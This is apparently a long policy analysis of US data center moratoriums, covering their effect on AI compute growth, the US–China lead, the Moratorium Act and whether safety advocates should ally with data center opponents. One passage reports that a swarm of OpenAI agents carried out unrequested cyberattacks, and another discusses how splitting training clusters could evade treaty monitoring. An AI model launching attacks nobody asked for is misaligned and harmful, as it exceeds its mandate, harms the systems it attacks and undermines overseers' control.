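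Researchers need compute to find better methods, so the true delay would be longer. Some forecasters assume that ten times as much compute for experiments makes AI research about 2.5 times as productive. On that assumption, a company with 37.5 percent less compute would do research about 17 percent more slowly, which adds a little over a month for every year the shortage lasts. If research depends more strongly on compute, the delay in capability comes closer to the full delay in compute.

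Companies can also choose what to cut. Suppose a company planned to use 40 percent of its compute for training and research and 60 percent for serving customers. If it ends up with 37.5 percent less compute than planned, it can keep all its training and research by cutting the compute for customers by more than 60 percent. Prices would rise and free versions would shrink, but the next model would still arrive on time.

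Masley also expects restrictions on new data centers to slow inference more than training, with little effect on the most advanced training runs. He thinks this would be bad for safety, because models would keep improving while the public had less chance to see what they can do. Location also makes inference easier to restrict. Training sites can be built on remote federal land, but inference needs data centers spread around the country, so it needs approval from more county boards. A company could avoid some restrictions, though, by keeping inference sites below New York's 50-megawatt limit, which would be harder with a training campus.

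The argument has limits. No company would choose to turn away more than half its customers, since their payments help fund the next training run and persuade investors to lend. It would spread the cuts, and some would fall on research. The distinction between research and inference compute also weakens during a takeoff, when the AI systems doing the research run on inference compute. A shortage that now makes an AI office assistant slower and more expensive would then reduce the number of AI systems doing research.

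### Blocking one training campus

Averages are a poor guide to frontier training because so much of it is concentrated at a few sites. Masley estimates that it happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no blocked data center that was one of them. A moratorium in an average state delays compute by a few days at most, but stopping a critical campus could delay one company's next model by a year or more.

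The delay would depend on when the block came. If a county refused a 1-gigawatt campus before construction started and the company had a second site with power and permits, it might lose a few months. If a court stopped the campus after a year of work, the company would have to start again at a new site, which would take 18 to 24 months to build after approval. Each lost year would cost the company about $5 billion, based on scaling up the Carnegie Endowment's figure tenfold. The company could limit the damage by renting capacity from a rival or by spreading the training run over several smaller sites, which is harder and less efficient.

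Blocking one company's construction would delay AI as a whole less than it would delay that company. If the next-best developer were four months behind, the most capable model in the world would arrive at most about four months late, however long the blocked company had to wait. Stopping all the leading developers at once would require blocking a dozen campuses in different states or passing a national law.

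The pauses that governors have promised would not affect most of these sites, because the pauses apply to new projects and the largest campuses are already under construction. Cleanview's October list includes 720 megawatts for Anthropic in West Virginia and 461 for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. The federal moratorium bill would affect these campuses, because it forbids companies to continue work they have begun.

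State air permits could still delay later phases. About half of the planned data center capacity in Texas would generate some or all of its own power, according to Rystad, and a company needs an air permit before it can run gas turbines. Applicants rarely get one within two months, which is the time between Abbott's pause and the one Hinojosa has promised. An expansion that needed new turbines at an existing campus could therefore stall even if the buildings had every approval. Refusing an air permit would be a more useful way to slow a particular company than a statewide construction ban, but a regulator who refused one for that reason would probably lose in court.

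### What the small numbers mean for both camps

If local friction barely slows AI, removing it would speed AI up very little. If closing New York to new data centers for a year sets the industry back by one to eight days of compute, then exempting data centers from the state's environmental review would move it forward by about as much. The case for the 500-megawatt project in Genesee County then has to rest on tax revenue, construction jobs and cheaper computing. A race with China adds almost nothing to that case, and City Journal's complaint that New York opted out of the race is mostly about where the money goes.

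The same numbers weaken the case for opposing a single site in order to slow AI. Blocking it would delay AI by a few hours or days, usually because the company would build in the next county instead. Residents who object to the noise or their electricity bills would still get what they want if the data center moved away.

Measures covering many states or the whole country would have larger effects. Closing nine states at once would set compute back by up to four months, and a longer national halt would set it back by more than a year. The permitting act that President Trump signed in December also applies nationwide, but it speeds up the building of transmission lines, which the International Energy Agency considers a significant bottleneck. It may therefore do more to speed up AI after 2030 than all the county moratoriums do to slow it. New turbine factories and faster grid connections could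 speed it up even more. People who want AI companies to get power sooner and people who want to slow AI both have more reason to focus on turbines and grid connections than on local zoning decisions.

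## What a US slowdown would do to rivals, and what the time would be worth

A national halt on data center construction could set American compute back by a year or more, but it would not bind anyone in China. When New York ordered its pause, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) replied that the infrastructure behind AI "will be built somewhere". The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* adds that Beijing would not slow down in return, and that the leading power tends to shape international rules. On this view, a country that slows down also loses influence over how others use AI.

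These warnings describe outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. If American companies train their models in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, the best models still belong to American companies. If Chinese models go from seven months behind to three, the United States still leads but has less time to slow down later without falling behind. The most serious outcome is Chinese models overtaking American ones.

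### China has the electricity but lacks the chips

China's main advantages are power and raw materials. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each level of the AI industry. It rates China ahead in energy, the G7 group far ahead in semiconductors and cloud services, and the two sides equal in AI models.

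It is less clear that Chinese companies build AI data centers faster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track the construction of a campus in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running after 20 months, about as long as Anthropic allows for an American site once it has its approvals. Another building was nearly complete in February 2025 but was not fully running until May 2026. It lacked some of its cooling towers for part of that time, and a chip shortage may also explain the delay. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the campus has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

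The computing equipment at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for every H100-equivalent (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), while an H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts at peak, or perhaps 1.3 with its share of the server. Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it doesn't give China more chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4 percent as much. Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In 2026 it has been using up a stockpile of foreign parts. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as China produced in 2028, it would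 reach about 11 percent.

The installed totals are less lopsided. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11 percent, measured in gigawatts, and assumes 15 percent by 2031. This measure overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips need more electricity for the same work. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives the United States roughly 16 times China's compute, while the customs data imply about seven times. Part of the difference may be chips that American companies own in other countries, and seven is the more cautious figure.

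Much of China's share consists of American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, which Epoch AI says American export rules generally allowed as of April 2026.

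Legal chip sales to China could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the sale would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. No plausible state moratorium would change the balance of computing power between the US and China by that much.

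China's position could improve after 2030. A commenter on the 2025 LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* saw a very serious chance that China would overtake the United States by then, because it might learn to make the most advanced chipmaking machines just as American power shortages got worse. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce such machines until after 2030. A long American halt would therefore be riskier than a short one.

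### How much of the lead a halt would use up

Estimates of the American lead in AI models have varied considerably during 2026. In April the federal testing center CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed.

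The evidence for a collapse was weaker than the headline suggested. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking, which reflects users' preferences between answers, but Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, Fable 5, in June. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek report in Spanish, describes Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's best. Businessweek also asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test is little help in judging which model is most capable. It is more useful for comparing prices, since the job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5.

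Later reports put the Chinese companies further back. 80,000 Hours says the best Chinese models now score about as well on dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months ago. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs.

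Suppose again that each year compute doubles and better methods triple what companies get from each calculation. Pauses in all nine states whose governors have promised or imposed them would delay compute growth by at most four months, but capability by only about six weeks. A complete national stop for a year would delay capability by four or five months, and somewhat more because researchers need chips to find better methods. A two-year stop would delay it by at least nine months. If Chinese companies kept their old pace, the state pauses would somewhat shorten the US lead of six to eight months, a one-year national stop would use up most of it, and a two-year stop would probably end it.

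Chinese companies would have trouble keeping that pace. They stay close partly by learning from American models, and Fist and colleagues estimated that stopping distillation alone would add about seven months to the American lead. They could not distill American models that had not been built yet. Taking the lead would also require far more compute than following closely. China has the equivalent of about two million H100s, so doubling that in a year would take more than twice Huawei's 2026 output. Even if China doubled its compute every year, it would need almost three years to match an American total that had stopped growing.

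This supports a short halt more than its opponents admit. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Each month of that lead used up by a construction halt leaves one less month for slowing the models later, when they might be more dangerous.

That drawback matters only if the United States would slow down later. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody had a clear answer and that the policies imply "the larger, the better". Qian blames a fear of losing the race, which makes Americans seize on selective evidence of Chinese strength. If Qian is right, the United States may never slow down, even if it saves its lead for that purpose.

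### Training in the Gulf and elsewhere

State pauses probably won't push many projects abroad, because about half of the expected US capacity that has not broken ground is in states without a pause. A national halt could push more abroad, and the Gulf monarchies have been eager to host data centers. The United Arab Emirates created MGX, a $100 billion fund for AI investment, and Saudi Arabia moved money into AI from its planned desert megacity, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center for OpenAI.

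Control of the chips in the UAE is divided. Under the plan the partners announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Exporting Nvidia's best chips there requires an American license, so Washington can attach terms and refuse later shipments. But the Emirati government controls the land, the power supply and the local police, and in a serious quarrel it could seize the machines. An American law on AI models could still bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, though American agencies would find it harder to inspect the site or guard it against spies.

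The war between the United States and Iran added a danger the companies had not planned for. On March 7, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. In April, Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle site too, but the Emirates denied it. Days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American and Israeli technology sites in a video that showed Stargate UAE in night vision.

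In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of compute, but could slow data center expansion and interrupt Gulf investment in AI. A company leaving the United States to escape delays could no longer assume that the Gulf would be quicker, and would also have to consider air defenses and insurance.

Other countries also want data centers. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in a handful of very large projects outside the United States and Europe, besides smaller plans in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Yet it forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031. Even if an American halt raised that share, a company would need a site with power, a willing host country and a year or two of construction to replace the capacity it had lost.

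### What the Moratorium Act's export ban would and would not prevent

Sanders's bill tries to block this escape route by banning exports of hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws. The Senate text covers computers, networking equipment and data storage as well as chips, and an American company could not send any of them to its own AI data center in Abu Dhabi.

The ban also covers reexports, which matters because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Without that provision, a chip could go from Taiwan to the Gulf without passing through an American port. The bill would also bar H200 sales to China, a tougher position than that of many people who call the bill a gift to Beijing.

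But the bill restricts hardware and has no rules on remote access. American and Chinese companies could both rent chips already in Malaysia or the Gulf. Even higher prices would give smugglers more incentive. The bill also appears to leave out chipmaking machines. They meet its definition of hardware because they contain integrated circuits, but a chip factory is neither an AI data center nor a place for training models. Stopping those sales would still depend on other export rules.

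The exception for countries with comparable laws might also let some countries get chips while the American moratorium continued. Such a country would need rules like those that would end the moratorium, on product approval, shared wealth, union jobs and local consent, but it would not need to have stopped building. A monarchy could decree these rules in a few weeks and then ask for chips while Congress was still debating its own. Much would depend on how strictly the Commerce Department judged whether a country's laws were comparable.

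### Whether a pause ends in a jump

Even if a halt did not help China, it might only postpone the danger. In the best-known version of this argument, Demis Hassabis describes a ten-year moratorium that leaves a teenager in a garage with the power of a data center. He also asked who besides the signers of the 2023 pause letter would have stopped, and who would have checked. He feared that after a moratorium the few leading companies, which now know each other, would face countless unknown competitors.

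The garage computer is an exaggeration. GPT-4 reportedly needed 25,000 chips, so a single chip would have to become 25,000 times as powerful to match them, which means doubling about every eight months for ten years. The computing power that a dollar buys has usually doubled every two or three years, a 10- to 30-fold gain in a decade. Better algorithms would help, but they would have to make up a large remaining gap.

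The danger is more realistic for companies. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slightly more than tripling each year. If every company stopped training for a year but kept building at that rate, the first model afterwards could use about three times as much compute as the largest site could supply before the pause. After a three-year pause, it could use about 35 times as much. Companies with no new models to sell might build more slowly, but even a single tripling would be a large jump.

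Under a halt on construction, unlike a pause in training, companies could keep training, so they would use the chips they had instead of building up a reserve. They could also take over chips from other users, since Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute. So frontier AI might keep advancing for some time after construction stopped. When the halt ended, new sites would take the usual 18 to 24 months to build, and the extra compute would arrive gradually.

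Chip upgrades are the exception. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, according to Epoch AI. If the halt allowed companies to replace old chips, they could multiply their compute inside existing buildings, and the halt would do much less to slow AI. If it forbade replacement, they could install better chips as soon as it ended, without waiting for new buildings, which would be close to the jump Hassabis described.

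The Senate bill does not define an upgrade, so it is unclear whether companies could replace chips in existing data centers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office says the House version would stop new construction and the "expansion" of existing sites, which leaves the same question open. The bill's supporters should want the stricter reading, which would bar replacing chips, because it would slow AI more, but they would then need a plan for ending the halt. Congress could limit how much compute companies may add each year afterwards, whereas the bill would let all construction resume at once, including on half-finished data centers. The resulting jump in compute might be smaller if chipmakers switched to other products during a long halt, since the export ban would also close most foreign markets to AI chips.

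According to the bill's findings, Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. His objection is strongest when a pause covers only some developers and leaves hardware growing.

### What would have to happen in the time gained

Koopman and Frazier of the Abundance Institute argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that a pause does not create time for safety work. They point out that three years have passed since the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and that none of the predicted catastrophes occurred. They think people learn to govern a technology by using it and finding its faults. They also think nobody proposed the rules that the pause was meant to make time for.

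Amodei agrees with Koopman and Frazier that a pause made little sense in 2023. But their claim that nobody proposed rules is wrong. PauseAI published a plan for a treaty in 2024, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a fuller one in 2025. Koopman and Frazier also wrote that AI systems had proved testable and that institutions kept them under control. A few months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. The attacks came nowhere near destroying a society, and people learned from them, which fits Koopman and Frazier's argument about finding faults through use. The attacks are harder to reconcile with their confidence that institutions have the systems under control.

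The most obvious use of the extra time is safety research. A one-year national halt would give researchers four or five more months with models of roughly the current ability. That could help them study known problems, such as why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. It would help less with faults that appear only in stronger models. Safety researchers also need chips, which the halt would make scarce, and companies might not give these researchers priority over paying customers.

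Passing new laws depends more on settling disputes than on having extra months. The permitting act went from introduction to signature in about nine weeks, but only after years of argument over permitting. The Obernolte and Trahan draft on outside audits had been public since June 2026, and more time alone would not settle the disputes over it. A construction halt could give companies a reason to bargain, though they could also use the time to lobby for its repeal.

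An agreement between governments would take the longest. Plan A allows one or two years just to develop chip-monitoring equipment, and a two-year American halt might use up the US lead over China. El Financiero found neither the Trump administration nor Beijing inclined to slow down. The Moratorium Act does not require an international agreement before construction resumes, so the halt could end before that work has begun.

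The companies' voluntary delays in 2026 are a small example of how such time might be used. Anthropic's safety researchers can work with a new model during its 14-day wait, but that wait and the company's six-week training delay both end on a set date, whatever the researchers have found.

The Moratorium Act has the opposite weakness, because it would last until Congress met a long list of conditions, most of them unrelated to whether a model is safe. A more useful pause would end when a specific task was done. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, for example, the company would have to wait until outside evaluators had tried to reproduce the agents' behavior and confirmed that its fix worked.

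Such a rule would apply to the model, not to construction. The government has already acted on models directly. In 2026, Masley notes, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models because of their hacking abilities. Restricting access may not stop a company from using a model in its own research, so a rule meant to give safety work more time would have to cover internal use as well.

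### Large campuses are easier to monitor

Any agreement to limit training needs a way to find out who is training what. Masley thinks it is lucky that frontier models now need a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat. He worries that pressure to spread the computing across smaller buildings would make it harder to know where frontier training happens.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site without inspecting it. Epoch AI's researchers tracked the one at Horinger through satellite images of its cooling tower fans, water vapor and parked cars, and combined these with company disclosures to estimate its power and compute. They could not see what the chips were computing, so a treaty would still need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside such sites, though inspectors would at least know where to go.

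Chips outside known sites are harder to count. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the number smuggled into China is more than five times its lower one. Its median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly 4 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The AI Futures Project expects only 1.5 percent of chips to escape tracing under Plan A. That figure could still be right, because smuggled chips may be in large data centers that inspectors would find, but it leaves little room for error.

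Moratoriums with a size limit could encourage companies to split large clusters across smaller sites. New York's order applies from 50 megawatts, so a company can avoid it by building at 49. A 5-gigawatt cluster would need just over a hundred such sites. That would make inspection harder but not hopeless, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than a thousand nuclear facilities. Each site could hold about 38,000 H100s, a little under half the compute that Horinger has now, so it would still be hard to hide. Sites of one or two megawatts would be a much bigger problem for inspectors, but splitting a training run that finely is inefficient, and few companies would do it to avoid a zoning hearing.

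So far the largest sites have kept growing, despite a hundred local moratoriums. Local resistance may even lead to fewer, larger sites when it drives companies to remote land, where a campus can be as large as the power supply allows. A national halt would be a greater risk to a later agreement if it pushed new training sites into countries that would not admit inspectors. The export ban would reduce that risk for new chips, but not for those already abroad.

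## Whether safety advocates gain from allying with data center opponents

A treaty, a limit on training or a national construction halt would each need more votes than people who fear superintelligence can deliver alone. Opponents of data centers can bring more votes. By the day after the November 2026 election, nine governors or governors-elect had promised or imposed some kind of pause. Some safety advocates want to join forces with these opponents. Others think the alliance would focus the public's attention on buildings and leave the most dangerous models unrestricted.

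### The case for a shared movement

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that whoever shows up organized will shape the law. AI companies have far more money and political influence than safety groups, so he thinks the cause needs allies with power of their own. He expects to find them among people protesting about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers.

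The safety movement's low turnout supports his argument. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Report, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Critics of a mass movement fear that more popular causes would crowd extinction risk out of legislation, and Transformer replies that legislation may not address it at all without a coalition. But legislators' priorities can differ from the public's. New York and California both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025 without a mass movement behind them.

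McCoy also thinks safety advocates and data center opponents are responding to the same problem. He calls lost jobs and unwanted data centers "symptoms" of a few billionaires holding power that nobody can check, and people who fear superintelligence have a similar worry. His argument fits jobs and surveillance well but water less well, because a data center that recycles all its water and pays its own power bills could still train a dangerous model.

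A practical argument for an alliance is that it could help safety advocates gain trust. A reader who replied to Transformer's April 2026 article *AI populism's safety problem* argued that Senator Bernie Sanders can talk about extinction without sounding like he is promoting the technology, because he also fights over electricity bills. The reader wants safety advocates to make trades with the populist left so that they will be heard the same way. Some advocates have started to do this. In February, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI met Sanders at their Berkeley offices, a month before he announced his moratorium bill.

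A bigger movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the labs shut. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a man who had posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate activism have not brought the violence one might expect against oil executives.

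### How many oppose data centers, and why

Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey of March 2–18, 2026. It asked whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, and 27 percent were in favor. Majorities in every party group were opposed, though 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

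In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults the same month, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Texas Scorecard. In late September, nearly three-quarters of voters were opposed, including 85 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

Polls by Heatmap Pro, a data service on energy projects, show that opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply within a year. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that the first poll, in August 2025, found 43 percent in favor of a data center near their homes and 42 percent against. When Heatmap Pro surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message from August 8 to 13, 2026, 75 percent were against, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans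 would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

These questions all concern a nearby site, so they measure what people want for their own town. In early September, the *New York Times* and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters about data centers for AI anywhere in the United States. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 34 percent in favor, but people who had voted for Trump in 2024 split almost evenly, with 49 percent in favor and 47 percent opposed, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*. Only 38 percent of all voters supported a total ban on further construction. A bipartisan majority wants data centers kept away from their own towns, but a campaign for a national halt would start with a narrower base.

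In April, Gallup asked data center opponents on its web panel to explain their opposition in their own words. The news site Zeale and The Washington Times (2026) published most of the breakdown of answers. The last line of the table comes from Lind (2026), an UnHerd essay hostile to the movement.

| Reason opponents gave | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Strain on water, energy, land and other resources | 50% |
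| Quality of life, such as traffic and property values | 22% |
| Higher bills and living costs | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse and privacy | 13% |
| Jobs, including AI replacing workers | 12% |
| "Scared of AI/Don't trust it/AI will take over" | 4% |

People could give several reasons, and Gallup did not say how far its groups overlap, so Masley puts the share who mentioned AI between 14 and 27 percent. The upper figure would be higher if Gallup counted worries about jobs separately. Either way, most opponents did not mention AI, and only 4 percent mentioned losing control of it. Still, if the April panel resembled the March sample, that 4 percent would be about 3 percent of all adults, or some 7 million people, far more than the few hundred who march.

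A poll's wording affects how much fear of AI it can measure. In March, Quinnipiac offered data center opponents three reasons, and 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water and 41 percent noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). AI was not an option, so those results cannot show that it doesn't matter to opponents. An open question like Gallup's avoids this problem but records what comes to mind first, and someone may mention water partly because they think it is used for something worthless or frightening.

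Conversely, a poll can overstate a fear by naming it. In September, 73 percent of the people Quinnipiac surveyed said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agreeing that extinction is worrying takes no effort, whereas the 4 percent raised it unprompted as a reason to stop a data center.

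Pollsters have tried to separate dislike of AI from dislike of data centers, with conflicting results. In April, Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as places that store and process data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally only from 51 to 55 percent, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, but by then many people probably thought of AI without the reminder. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose 12 points in about four months, to 61 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July, while opinions about regulating AI stayed flat. Those unchanged opinions can hardly explain the sudden rise, although they could explain part of the existing opposition.

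The best evidence on the other side is a randomized experiment described in the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. It compared opinions of data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and the institute concluded that people judge the other three on their own pros and cons but judge a proposed data center by their opinion of the AI industry. Masley cites contrary evidence that only 5 to 8 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, Microsoft or Amazon, and that Amazon's warehouses are popular. Both findings could be true if people dislike the AI industry but not the companies whose other services they use.

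Lind takes the party gap in Gallup's results as a sign that city Democrats who live far from any construction site oppose data centers because it is fashionable. But Jones reports no meaningful difference in total opposition between urban and rural residents.

The most encouraging poll for an alliance came from the AI Policy Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI and so has a stake in the result. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports the institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 57 percent would keep out a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules. When safety guardrails were attached to the same data center, opposition fell to 38 percent and 47 percent would allow it. Respondents may have taken "guardrails" to cover almost anything they wanted, so the result doesn't show that voters would accept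 a local data center in exchange for a specific safety measure, such as an outside audit of model weights.

### Safety as the junior partner

Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, argued in April that safety is "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. He cited Anton Leicht's reasoning that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and more supporters, so safety advocates lose when the partners' aims conflict. Hashim saw this imbalance at the launch of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, where Sanders spoke about extinction at length but Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" only for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expected her to lead the populist left after Sanders and asked whether safety would remain a concern once she did.

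Less than three months later, her House bill left out the March announcement's reference to the future of humanity, as Hashim had feared, but kept the rest of the safety condition. In October, however, a partner of Food & Water Watch called in Common Dreams for a ban on superintelligence alongside the moratorium. The group risked little by adding that demand, since no vote was near. The test of its commitment would be a negotiation in which Congress offered clean power and lower bills in return for dropping the ban.

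Leicht would rather not build a popular movement at all. He thinks safety advocates have two assets, the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also admits that he doesn't know how to close the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. Hashim shares his doubts about the coalition but thinks it "optimistic, if not naive" to expect experts to win strict rules without popular pressure. The permitting act of December supports Hashim's view. Voters had complained about data centers' grid costs but not about a lack of security or testing duties, and the act protects households from those costs without imposing any such duties.

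Safety advocates can still gain as junior partners in an alliance when their requests don't require their allies to give anything up. A union has no reason to object if a bill on data center wages also requires companies to report serious incidents with their models. But safety advocates lose environmental groups' support for a halt once those groups have won their demands on water and power.

### The cost of repeating false claims

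Masley has followed the debate over data centers for a year and a half, and he thinks many of the most popular claims are wrong. One widely read *New York Times* headline said that families' taps ran dry when Meta built next door. According to Masley, the story was about the data center's construction, not the water it uses in operation. Another claim, that data centers raised electricity bills by 267 percent, comes from a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeated the figure as though it described household bills.

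Masley bases his argument for honesty on how strange the safety case already sounds. Advocates ask people to believe that machines might one day outthink and override them. Listeners can't check that, so they judge advocates by claims they can check, such as how much water a data center uses. An advocate who goes along with a false number gives listeners a reason to dismiss the safety case too. Masley recalls a panelist who asked whether effective altruism, a movement that has worried about AI for a decade, was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon", and he calls it the most painful sentence he heard that year.

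He also thinks bad statistics attract the wrong recruits, people who will not question a claim they like. And he worries that such statistics lead the public to underrate AI. Someone who believes a chatbot wastes enormous resources to do the work of a search engine will find it hard to believe that it is becoming dangerous. Many people in an angry crowd at a zoning hearing may therefore think AI is a useless fad and have no reason to support a treaty against superintelligence.

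As far as Masley knows, no AI safety group spreads the false numbers, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. So he is mostly warning about what an alliance might tempt people to do. He once made a mistake himself, writing that support for a data center rose 31 points when voters learned that it would recycle its water. He retracted the point after a reader explained that 31 percent of voters had merely become more favorable.

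Safety advocates can join an alliance without repeating its false claims, but correcting those claims is awkward. The reader who urged advocates to earn trust wants them to stand with the populist left on causes they would not have chosen. Masley wants them to tell new allies where they are mistaken, as they would tell an intelligent friend. An advocate who does this often and in public will soon lose those allies' trust. The easiest way to avoid this conflict is to support the complaints that hold up. Congress took the complaint about grid costs seriously enough to pass a law on it, and Masley counts the pollution from xAI's data center in Memphis among the biggest real problems at any recent site.

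### Whether a moratorium takes the place of a safety law

Masley also objects that politicians could get credit for acting on AI by opposing data centers. He imagines one candidate who wants strict rules on AI models and another who wants to ban data centers, and he fears that voters would call the second one tougher. A politician who has passed a moratorium can claim to have acted on AI, which makes a later bill on frontier models seem unnecessary. Masley is unsure about this, but he thinks it would be a disaster for public support for governing advanced AI. He also considers state moratoriums a dangerous distraction if they do little for safety, as the estimates of hours or days suggest.

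New York is limited evidence against the prediction. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. About half a year later, the legislature passed its moratorium bill and Hochul ordered her own pause. The moratorium did not replace the safety law, but Masley's worry is about safety bills that come after a moratorium. A proposal to strengthen the RAISE Act while the pause was in force would be a real test.

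California has a safety law but no statewide halt to data center construction. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the biggest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In the autumn of 2026 he signed more bills that regulate the industry but let construction continue, and most of them will not take effect until 2028, according to Common Dreams. The two states' experience suggests that a state can pass a safety law without taking strong action against data centers, and that it can also do both.

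States that started by regulating data centers are a better test. Texas froze new data center connections in August. Its main AI law, from 2025, deals mostly with deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage suicide, and with how government uses AI. Pennsylvania's August order sets terms on power, water and hiring but none on AI models. The two cases show that a governor can respond to public anger about AI without regulating the models. They don't show that data center measures replaced safety legislation, because neither state had a frontier safety bill that lost to them.

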